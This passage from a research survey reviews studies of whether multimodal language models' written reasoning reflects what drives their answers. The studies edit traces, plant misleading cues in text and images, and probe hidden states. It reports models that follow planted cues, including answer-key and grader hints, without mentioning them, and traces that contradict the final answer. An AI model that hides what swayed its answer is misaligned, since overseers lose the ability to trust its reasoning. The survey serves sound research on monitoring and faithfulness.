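| Qwen3-14B | Same one repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% |

The differences at 128 examples are small, at 1.3 and 2.5 points, but Chung and colleagues take them as direct evidence that models absorb procedures from the rationales. When every rationale was the same, the 8-billion-parameter model kept almost nine-tenths of its improvement from 16 to 128 examples, and the larger model kept about half. So the content of the rationales seems to matter somewhat, but much of the benefit came from something else, such as the extra questions and answers.

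The content of a worked solution can also mislead the model. Haonan Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. As examples, they gave the models long DeepSeek-R1 traces for problems similar to the query. One trace lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard maths exam, by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. In one case, the example problem banned adjacent pairs, and the model applied that ban to a query that allowed pairs of occupied chairs but not three in a row.

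Another example from Haonan Wang and colleagues is less convincing. The query asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, but Wang and colleagues call this a mistake copied from the demonstration. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even, and divisibility by 11 makes it a multiple of 11. Four different digits from this set add up to between 10 and 26, so the difference is at most 16 and must therefore be 0. The model may still have copied the step from the demonstration.

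The style of a worked solution seems to matter at least as much as its correctness. Chung and colleagues found that models did better with rationales they had written themselves than with the dataset's or a stronger model's, even when their own rationales ended in wrong answers. This advantage shrank in stronger models. Pushkin and colleagues found a similar effect in Mathstral-7B, a maths model. It scored 83.8% on GSM8K without examples, 83.3% with eight of its own correct solutions and 73.0% with eight from the dataset.

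The length of the demonstrated reasoning can affect results too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new text model, found that longer rationales generally raised scores on a maths benchmark, though the effect varied by model. On harder problems, demonstrations could restrict how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out. When Chung and colleagues increased the number of examples in their geometry test from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's reasoning became 24% shorter and its accuracy rose. They suggest that the model had learned the procedures and needed less reasoning to apply them. It may also have been imitating the concise solutions in the dataset.

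*Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) examined reasoning traces from vision-language models that had failed visual puzzles. The puzzles require inferring a pattern from several given cases. In most of these traces, the model barely referred to the cases, even when prompted to. This fits the view that models neglect their examples, but a model can also use an example without mentioning it.

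### Examples with a misleading cue

Demonstrations can also teach a shortcut. Balasubramanian and colleagues gave models 25 examples in which a cue, such as an asterisk, always pointed to the right answer. They measured the accuracy gap, which is how much more accurate a model is when the cue points to the right answer than when it points to the wrong one. For comparison, they also tested the models with 25 examples that lacked this pattern and with no examples.

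The biased examples measurably widened the gap only for the group containing QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The researchers class these models as trained by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers. The other models showed no statistically clear increase. They included LLaVA-CoT, which learned to reason by imitating written solutions, and VLM-R1, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The researchers put both in the same category, although VLM-R1's developers trained it by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the cause, and the groups also differ in size, developer and general ability. Many models in both groups already had large gaps without biased examples.

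QVQ, the Gemini models and o4-mini did not mention the cue more often in their traces after seeing 25 examples of it, which surprised the researchers. The models had learned to follow a pattern, so they learned more than an answer format from the examples. The examples consisted of questions and answers, with no reasoning that mentioned the cue.

When the cue was in the text, the researchers also left the images out of the examples to make the cue more effective. The questions asked which of two objects was closer to the camera, which nobody can work out without the photo, so the cue was the only reliable guide to the answers in those examples. With the images included, the models could have learned to judge distance instead and might have relied less on the cue. When the cue was in the images, the photos had to stay, so the researchers excluded many of the open models, which handle multiple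 images poorly.

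## Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

The simplest test is to ask a model the same questions with and without a reasoning trace. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, did this on 12 tasks with 14 models that had no special training in reasoning, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prompt told the model to answer directly, and the other told it to think first. They report these average changes:

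| Task | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Maths problems with figures | +6.1% |
| Questions about several images | +4.9% |
| Science questions | +2.9% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Drawing a box around a described object | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models often did better with reasoning, while smaller ones often did worse. Most tasks had only 200 questions, which each model answered once, so the smaller changes are rough estimates.

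Jin and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the model can do most of the task in text. In a geometry problem, the model reads the figure and then does algebra. Given several images, models tended to describe each one and reason from the descriptions. When the task is mainly visual, the extra steps may only distract the model. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed the vehicles in a picture one by one, found seven of the nine, and answered "7". Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, report that reasoning also hurt performance on spatial questions.

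A possible cause is that the model makes less use of the image as the trace grows. Jin and colleagues found that attention shifts from visual tokens to the reasoning text, and that reasoning models express doubt about their reading of the image less often later in the trace. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* that attention also drifts away from the parts of the image relevant to the question. They call this the underlying cause of the errors, but attention measurements alone can't establish that.

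Jin and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with the models they were built from. The five open reasoning models improved only slightly on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 24.7% on algorithm puzzles. The two versions of a model differ in training as well as in whether they write a trace, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the trace.

### Switching off a reasoning model's trace

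Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. They kept each model fixed and suppressed its reasoning by filling in the trace with "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer."

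Across five sets of questions, mostly about where things are, accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 2.3 points. The two largest gains were on questions that require at least two steps of reasoning, where one would expect a trace to help most. SpaceR rose from 54.4% to 60.5% on them and ViGoRL-Spatial from 56.0% to 61.2%, about level with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This set has only about 310 questions, so a gain of 6 points is about 19 answers. (The paper's text names Video-R1 and Vision-R1 as the models that changed most, but its table doesn't support this.)

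An unchanged accuracy doesn't mean that the trace had no effect, because a trace can correct some answers and spoil just as many others. The models' confidence did change consistently. Zhao and colleagues measured it by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. It rose in every reported comparison when they suppressed the reasoning, for example from 0.15 to 4.13 for Video-R1 on a set called CV-Bench. At one point the paper takes this as a sign that thinking makes models more cautious, but the result points the other way, since the models were more certain after reasoning. That is what one would expect if a trace usually ends by naming an option, which the model then repeats. The added certainty doesn't have to come from better evidence.

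### Editing the trace

A more direct test is to let the model write its trace, change it, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a photo shows five apples and two pears, and the question is how many more apples there are than pears. The model writes "There are five apples. There are two pears. Five minus two is three." and answers 3. A researcher could try these changes:

| Test | What replaces the trace | What it suggests if the answer is still 3 |
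|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | "There are five apples." | The model didn't need the later steps |
| Insert a mistake | "There are five apples. There are four pears.", after which the model continues | The model ignored or corrected the mistake |
| Use filler | Dots of the same length | The model didn't need the content, though it may have used the extra computation |
| Paraphrase | "I see two pears and five apples, so three more apples." | The exact wording carried no hidden information |
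| Swap traces | A trace from a photo with six apples and two pears | The model got the answer from somewhere else |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues developed the first four tests for text models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They concluded from the paraphrasing test that information hidden in the wording was not an important source of the accuracy gained from reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used truncation and added mistakes to compare ways of producing a trace. Adding mistakes changed the answer much more often when the model had split the question into smaller ones than when it had written an ordinary chain of thought.

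Later work on text shows that the effect on the answer depends on how the trace is edited. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that deleting the end of a trace usually disrupted the answer less than inserting an error. Models often copied a plausible but wrong final value inserted into the trace. In the fruit example, a model that answers 1 after reading "so the answer is 1" may have copied the number without using the earlier steps.

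The edits also differ in size. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of text models in several languages, traces with an added mistake had a median similarity to the originals of at least 0.99. For paraphrases, the median was only 0.68 to 0.82, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. A paraphrase can therefore change an answer by changing the trace's content.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models often recovered from edits to their reasoning traces by expressing doubt and reconsidering. Paraphrasing the traces suppressed these expressions of doubt and led to shorter, less accurate reasoning. Adding neutral text more than tripled the length of the trace.

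A model's answer can vary from run to run, so a single changed answer is weak evidence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) therefore sampled 100 responses to each of 50 questions from each of three text models, with and without a hint inserted in the trace.

### Wrong reasoning and wrong captions

Zhao and colleagues applied the mistake test to images. They chose a wrong option at random and began the model's trace with a false statement that supported it. In a separate condition, they put a similar false statement before the question as a caption.

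One photo showed yellow apples at the bottom right, and the inserted reasoning placed them at the top. SpaceR continued the false reasoning and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then answered "bottom right". In another case, Vision-R1 was given the false statement that a boat was far from some potted plants. It wrote that there might be a contradiction, concluded that the boat was next to the plants, and answered correctly.

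Both kinds of false text substantially lowered the accuracy of the open models. Wrong reasoning pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Adding "But I think" after the wrong reasoning restored much of that probability, so the models still had access to the correct answer. The failures also don't seem to come from forcing an unsure model to guess, because no model chose an added "I'm not sure" option for more than about 12% of questions on average in any condition.

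To measure consistency, they had the text model Qwen3-32B judge whether the last conclusion in each trace matched the answer. Two other judge models agreed with it on 89% to 94% of responses. After wrong reasoning, many correct answers contradicted the trace's conclusion, as in the apples example. The models that kept the highest accuracy were also the least consistent, even on unaltered questions. Wrong captions caused fewer mismatches, but 10% to 15% of responses were still correct answers that contradicted the trace.

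Zhao and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, but a trace that matches the answer may still have been written to justify an answer the model already favoured. A mismatch is more informative, because if SpaceR's trace concludes "top" and the model answers "bottom right", something other than that conclusion determined the answer.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy than the open models and were much more consistent, but the comparison isn't exact. The researchers could not write into these models' traces, so they put the false reasoning in the prompt and insisted that the model continue from it. The text they assessed was also not these models' raw trace.

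In some of the errors after wrong captions, the model had read the image correctly. Given a photo of four bananas and the statement "This is an image with zero bananas", Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the photo clearly showed four. It then wrote that the user probably wanted it to accept the statement as a premise, and answered 0. The statement caused the wrong answer, and the trace included the reasoning that led from one to the other.

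### A corrected trace also suggests an answer

If a wrong trace can spoil an answer, a good trace should be able to repair one. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 50 recoloured photos. Each prompt contained two planted cues, a mark on the image and a sentence, that both endorsed the same wrong option. The researchers kept the cues in place, inserted different texts where the trace would go, and recorded which option the model then favoured:

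| Text before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 |
| The trace the model wrote with the cues present | 3 of 50 |
| The trace it wrote without the cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 of 50 |
| The trace it wrote without the cues, edited to remove the answer | 1 of 50 |

When given only the suggested answer, the model followed it in all 50 cases, including the 12 where that answer was wrong. When given the full trace of the reasoning that had led to the answer, it gave that answer in 41 cases. This comparison weakens the evidence from the third row, which alone would look like good evidence that sound reasoning repairs the answer.

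The last row doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. The edited traces were mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, so the edit had removed more than the answer. In a question about an object's colour, the relevant observation and the answer are almost the same sentence, so it is hard to remove only the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also did not test traces from other photos or filler of the same length, which would have helped separate the reasoning's content from its form.

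The researchers ran these answer-only controls on only one model and one task. Traces written without the cues raised accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons on open models and made no difference in the other 3. They also raised it in 6 of 7 comparisons on hosted models, where the researchers had to supply the trace in the user's message. In the seventh, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna fell from 17 to 11 correct answers out of 46 on questions about coloured polygons. Where the researchers didn't run the answer-only control, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

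### Why neither outcome settles faithfulness

The difficulty is easier to see with the influences written out. As before, $I$, $Q$, $R$ and $A$ are the image, question, trace and answer. Let $U$ stand for anything else that sways the model, such as a planted cue or an expectation from training:

$$R = g(I, Q, U), \qquad A = f(I, Q, R, U)$$

Editing the trace tests whether $f$ depends on $R$. If the answer doesn't change, the trace may still have contributed, because the model may have more than one way to reach the answer. For example, it might be able to count the fruit in the photo and also to take the numbers from the trace. The answer would then stay at 3 if the trace were replaced with filler, or if the photo were blanked and the trace kept. Only removing both would show that the model was using either one, so editing the trace alone would wrongly suggest that the trace did nothing.

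If the answer changes, the model responded to the new text. But it may generally follow whatever text precedes the answer, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did when it adopted every bare suggestion. Balasubramanian and colleagues' objection that the model would not have written the edited text also applies here.

We also can't learn anything about $U$ from a changed answer. $U$ can shape both the trace and the answer, as the asterisk did in the mug example. In a real case from Rahimiakbar and colleagues' results, the model got every question wrong with no trace at all, so the cues could mislead it without the trace. Replacing the trace still corrected more than half of the answers, so the trace could change the answer even though the cues could also affect it more directly.

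### Audio

Whether written reasoning helps an audio model seems to depend on the model and the task. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a new audio reasoning model, says that earlier ones consistently performed better with little or no reasoning. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking variants in families such as Audio Flamingo 3 and MiMo-Audio. The thinking variants were on average about 3 points more accurate on tasks that mostly required recognising a pattern, and about 12 points more accurate on two-step tasks.

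*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied all four of Lanham and colleagues' tests to Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, using questions about speech, animal sounds, music and other audio. Paraphrasing the trace almost never changed the answer. Cutting it short, adding mistakes or replacing it with "lorem ipsum" changed the answer more often when more of the trace was affected. The paper concludes that the traces are generally faithful to the answers. The results show that the answers depend on the content of the trace, but the limits of editing tests apply here too.

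The researchers also altered the audio and found that the traces depended less closely on it. They replaced part or all of each recording with silence and had a text model rate how similar the new trace was to the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). On the MMAU benchmark, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 4.41 when a fifth of the recording was silent and still scored 3.65 when all of it was. It often described sounds that weren't there, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni frequently reported that it could hear nothing. Some of the similarity may come from the questions, which can reveal what the recording contains.

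In another test, when a voice repeating a wrong answer was added to the recordings, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animals fell from about 75% to about 25%. So an audio model's answer can closely follow its written reasoning even when that reasoning depends too little on the relevant sounds.

### Video

*Rethinking Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Videos* (2025) found that ordinary traces bring limited benefits for the computation they require. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) found that the logic in wrong traces was often sound but started from an invented detail. If a model writes that a man is holding a red ball that isn't there, everything after it builds on that mistake, which can spoil an answer the model would have got right by answering directly.

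The most careful video experiment removes what the trace refers to and leaves the trace itself alone. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to give a time span and a box on the screen for every step of their reasoning. They then blacked out the cited boxes and ran the model again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. The measure is

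$$\Delta = f_{\text{cited}} - f_{\text{random}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong.

| Videos | Cited boxes blacked out | Random boxes blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (computer-generated collisions) | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA (real scenes) | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On the real videos, hiding the cited boxes hurt the models' answers only slightly more than hiding random ones, although a separate object detector confirmed that the boxes were generally on the right objects. This is largely because the models learned from their training data to cite an object in about two of the 16 frames they receive, while the object is typically visible in 14. When the researchers hid the object in every frame, 10.2% of the correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% for the control. The models therefore used the object to some extent but didn't need the particular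 frames they cited.

The model writes a new trace each time the video changes, so this test shows whether the answer needs the cited part of the video, not whether the answer depends on the trace. These models may also rely on their traces more than most models do, because for half of the training examples, the researchers corrupted a step in the trace and penalised the model if it still answered correctly.

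## Does the reasoning mention the cues that swayed the answer?

Editing a trace can show that the text affects the answer, but not that the text leaves something out. To look for omissions, researchers add a cue unrelated to the evidence, check that it changes the answer, and then search the trace for any mention of it.

### The planted-cue test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applies the test to text models in four steps:

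1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Choose a wrong option at random, add a cue that points to it, and ask again.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to that option.
4. Check whether the new trace acknowledges the cue.

The result is

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose trace acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers that changed to the cued option}}$$

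The third step matters because a trace can't be expected to mention a cue that made no difference. This step also keeps the rate from reflecting how often the model follows the cue. A model that follows a cue twice and mentions it once has a rate of 50%, the same as a model that follows it 500 times and mentions it 250 times.

Young asked each question once with each cue and once without. An unsure model can switch options after almost any change to the prompt, and in such a case silence about the cue isn't much of an omission. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, allow for this by sampling ten answers with the cue and ten without:

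$$\text{total effect} = P(\text{cued option} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{cued option} \mid \text{no cue})$$

If a model picks the option 70% of the time with the cue and 10% of the time without it, the cue raises the rate by 60 percentage points, and the model would probably have picked the option anyway in about one in seven of the cases where it did so with the cue.

### Results from text models

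In an early version of the test, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning traces (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). In 2025, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with hints such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

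Young reports higher rates. He tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that had changed to match a written cue. By his main measure, the traces acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young used more explicit cues and a broader criterion for acknowledgment, and the hosted version of the model may also have changed, so the increase doesn't show that the model had improved.

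The result also depends on whether a researcher reads the reasoning trace or the final answer. A keyword search found words from the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% of the traces and 0.0% of the final answers.

Models seem to name cues even when they don't need the trace to work out what the cue means. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven text models with cues they had to decode, such as a small puzzle whose solution was the suggested answer. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. Nobody had told them to hide it, though, so the result doesn't extend to models with a reason to conceal a cue.

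### What counts as acknowledgment

In these studies, a program or another language model usually labels the traces, and the acknowledgment rate depends partly on the labelling method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, labelled the same 10,276 traces in several ways. One method counted a trace as acknowledging the cue if it contained a phrase such as "the professor said", and passed the rest to a panel of three language models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer.

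| Cue | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A tag in the prompt lists B as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor cue. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the first method found an acknowledgment and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. A trace can mention the professor and then contain only reasoning about the subject matter. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the research question. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other.

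*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting how often the trace states an intention to follow the cue. A trace can mention the cue and still fail this test, for example by noting the user's preference and later endorsing the same view without connecting the two.

Of these criteria, explicit mention of the cue is the easiest to label reliably. A judge that reads only the trace has to guess whether the answer depended on the cue, because that is a fact about the model's processing.

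### Cues in the question and cues in the image

Balasubramanian and colleagues brought the test to vision-language models. They used 100 questions from the depth section of CV-Bench, a set of questions about photos. Each photo has coloured boxes around two objects, and the model has to say which object is closer to the camera. The researchers chose these questions because models find them fairly hard, which makes a shortcut more tempting. They planted six cues, three in the text and three in the image:

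| In the text | In the image |
|---|---|
| A hint: "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written on the photo |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | The left-right arrangement of the objects |

Each question came in two versions, one with the cue pointing to the right answer and one with it pointing to the wrong answer. The researchers looked at the traces only if the accuracy gap between the two versions was statistically significant. Their test counts the questions that the model got right only when the cue was right ($a$) and those it got right only when the cue was wrong ($b$), and computes

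$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

With $a = 20$ and $b = 5$, for example, this gives 9, well above the usual threshold of about 3.8. Questions that the model gets right in both versions, or wrong in both, don't affect the result.

GPT-4.1 then sorted the traces into three groups. A trace is "relied" if it gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer, "discarded" if it mentions the cue but doesn't use it, and "unmentioned" if the cue doesn't appear. Only "relied" traces count as acknowledging the cue. The rates cover only questions where the answer followed the cue in both versions.

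The models' reasoning mentioned text cues more often than image cues, and written hints more often than subtle marks. It hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right arrangement, even when these had measurably changed the answers.

The paper groups QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini as trained by reinforcement learning. Their reasoning mentioned the cues much more often than that of the other models, for which the rate was close to zero however large the accuracy gap was. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be enough to make a model's reasoning mention cues, because VLM-R1, one of the other models, was also trained with it.

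Traces were more likely to mention a cue that pointed to the wrong answer than one that pointed to the right answer, possibly because the model comments on the conflict between a misleading cue and the photo. Tests with misleading cues may therefore overstate how often models mention the helpful cues they use.

It is unclear from the table whether a cue is harder to name when it is in the image, because the paired cues differ in other ways too. A thick box in a photo, for example, is a different mark from an asterisk in text. The written hint is the closest match, and models named it more often when it was in the question. But Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put the same misleading sentences in either the prompt or the image, and for most of them, placement made little difference to how much the sentences swayed the models or how easily another model could detect that influence from the trace.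 Their geometry problems had the question itself in the image, so the models had to read text there anyway.

One of their hints, a line of debugging output that gave a "reward estimate" of B, barely affected the answers as ordinary text but affected them more when it was in the image. So whether a cue consists of words, and how explicit those words are, may matter as much as whether it appears in the image or the text.

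### Cues that nobody planted

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested two datasets that contain misleading patterns of their own. In Waterbirds, the model classifies a bird as a water bird or a land bird, and some photos have the wrong background, such as a duck in a forest. In CelebA, it classifies celebrities as blond or not blond, and most of the blond celebrities are women. The table shows accuracy on photos that fit the pattern and on photos that break it, and how often the trace relied on the background or gender.

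| Model | Waterbirds: fits / breaks | Background named | CelebA: fits / breaks | Gender named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% / 64% | 76% | 91% / 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% / 36% | 94% | 94% / 87% | 0% |
| VLM-R1 | 93% / 29% | 83% | 85% / 89% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% / 85% | 87% | 93% / 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 90% | 70% | 92% / 87% | 0% |

The paper calls this a stark disparity in faithfulness. It suggests that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as with water behind a bird, and omit it when it doesn't, as with gender and hair colour.

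The CelebA results are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The differences in accuracy are small, and for VLM-R1 the difference is reversed, so gender probably swayed few of the answers. If an answer was based only on the hair, reasoning that describes the hair and doesn't mention gender is accurate. The two groups of photos also show different people, so we can't tell which answers would have changed if only the person's gender had been different.

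The Waterbirds results complicate the claim about training. LLaVA-CoT's traces almost never mentioned the planted cues, but they mentioned the background more often than those of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning may make models more likely to mention hints and marks, but on this task models trained without it were no less likely to mention what they used.

### Traces that argue for the other answer

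Some traces reason towards one answer and then give the other. In one of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples, the trace describes a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer, without mentioning the cue. Another trace reasons that a desk can't be closer than a pillow, then cites the hint as the reason for choosing the desk.

The researchers call such traces inconsistent and had GPT-4.1 label them separately. They were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. In models without special training in reasoning, most inconsistent traces didn't mention the cue. The researchers suggest using inconsistency as a warning sign, because a reader can spot it without knowing what the cue was.

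Inconsistent reasoning traces would be an unreliable warning that a cue swayed the answer. They were less frequent with image cues, which models also tend to leave unmentioned, so they are least helpful where a warning would be most useful. Zhao and colleagues also found inconsistency on unaltered questions, which had no cue.

### Fewer silent errors, but more errors

Rahimiakbar and colleagues added a second cue to test whether a model that names a cue more often also resists it better. In one of their scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reports that an eight-sided polygon is purple. When either a sentence or marks on the image indicate "red", it answers "red" and doesn't mention the cue.

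One experiment compared two conditions on the same 50 scenes, all of which the model answered correctly without cues. In one condition, only the image contained a cue favoring a wrong option. In the other, a sentence also said that option was correct.

| Outcome | Image cue | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong option | 44 | 49 |
| Did so without naming any cue | 40 | 6 |

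An evaluation that reported only the second row would suggest a great improvement, but the model made more errors with both cues than with one. The two rows are related by

$$\text{silent error rate} = \text{error rate} \times \left[1 - P(\text{cue named} \mid \text{error})\right]$$

With the image cue alone, the cue appeared in the trace in 4 of the 44 errors, so the silent rate is 0.88 × (1 − 4/44) = 0.80. With both cues, at least one appeared in the trace in 43 of the 49 errors, so the silent rate is 0.98 × (1 − 43/49) = 0.12. A lower silent rate can therefore mean that the model follows cues less often, or only that they appear in its traces more often.

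Nearly all of the increase in mentions came from traces that mentioned the new sentence, while the marks on the image went almost as unmentioned as before. In the 49 errors made with both cues present, 35 traces mentioned only the text cue, 3 only the image cue, 5 both and 6 neither. Traces therefore mentioned the image cue in 8 of 49 errors, compared with 4 of 44 before.

The rise from 44 to 49 errors is less certain than the drop from 40 to 6. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, but it includes zero after correcting for all 24 comparisons of this kind. The researchers also chose to focus on this model and task after seeing the results. Neither point affects the main conclusion, which requires only that a model can mention the cues more often without making fewer errors.

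Results for the other models and for recoloured photos vary. The number in brackets is how many of the errors were silent:

| Model | Task | Scenes | Errors, image cue | Errors, both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Polygons | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Polygons | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
| Gemma3-4B | Polygons | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Photos | 68 | 19 (19) | 57 (49 or 50) |
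| Qwen3.5-9B | Photos | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Photos | 41 | 12 (12) | 27 (14) |
| Gemma3-4B | Photos | 26 | 8 (7) | 24 (23) |

On the photos, the share of InternVL3.5-8B's errors with a cue mentioned in the reasoning rose from zero to about half. The number of errors with no cue mentioned still rose from 12 to 14, because total errors more than doubled.

A language model labelled these traces too, but it only had to find explicit references to a cue. In a check on 100 responses, its labels matched the humans' final labels in 54 of 55 judgments about image cues and all 58 about text cues. This agreement is much higher than that between Young's two methods, although the sample is small.

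### Naming a cue and resisting it

Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest example of a model whose mention of a cue did not help predict its answer. On the polygon scenes with both cues present, all 48 of its traces named a cue, but the model followed the cues in 24 cases and resisted them in the other 24.

Across all the models and tasks, Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that models followed a cue more often when their reasoning traces named it. This pattern appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three were statistically clear after correction, and leaving out a single model could reverse half of the results. The labels also don't distinguish traces that endorse a cue from traces that reject it.

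Rewording a cue can change how often a model mentions it without changing how many errors the model makes. When a sentence attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 43 errors on 49 scenes, the same number as in the comparison condition, but the errors where its reasoning didn't mention the cue fell from 39 to 5. Prompts that ask the model to acknowledge cues can have a similar effect.

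Hosted models also differed from task to task. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. It followed them on 12 of 34 polygon scenes and didn't mention them in half of those cases. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. These samples are too small and the settings too varied to support a ranking, but they show that one acknowledgment rate can't describe a model in general.

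### What the hidden states can show

If a trace doesn't mention a cue, the model's internal states might still reveal it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a form of activation patching that uses a second prompt to help read out what a state contains. They ran the model on a polygon scene with a misleading image cue, saved the state at the end of the word "FINAL:", just before the answer, and inserted it into a text-only prompt that contained no reasoning. They then compared how much probability the model gave to the endorsed wrong option with how much it gave when the inserted state came from the same scene without the cue.

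At the latest of the three depths tested, the state from the run with the cue raised the wrong option's share by 38.5 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8.3 in Qwen3.5-9B and 48.5 in InternVL3.5-8B, on 30 scenes per model. At the two earlier depths, the effect wasn't statistically clear after correction.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also looked separately at the cases in which the answer had switched to the endorsed option. In these cases, the share rose from 20.7% to 46.5% when the trace didn't mention the cue and from 9.0% to 73.5% when it did, though the trace mentioned the cue in only four cases. So a preference for the wrong option was present in the state whether or not the trace mentioned the cue.

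This doesn't show that the state represents the cue. The model is about to answer at that position, so the state should lean towards the answer, whatever caused that leaning. Reading the probabilities directly from the original run gave similar shifts of 40.2, 8.9 and 59.3 points. When the researchers moved a state into the prompt for a different scene, where the letters stood for other colours, it could favour the letter from the original scene. That suggests the state carried something like "answer C", not "the mark is next to red". For Qwen3.5-9B, the transferred state didn't clearly raise the wrong option's share above its level without the transfer.

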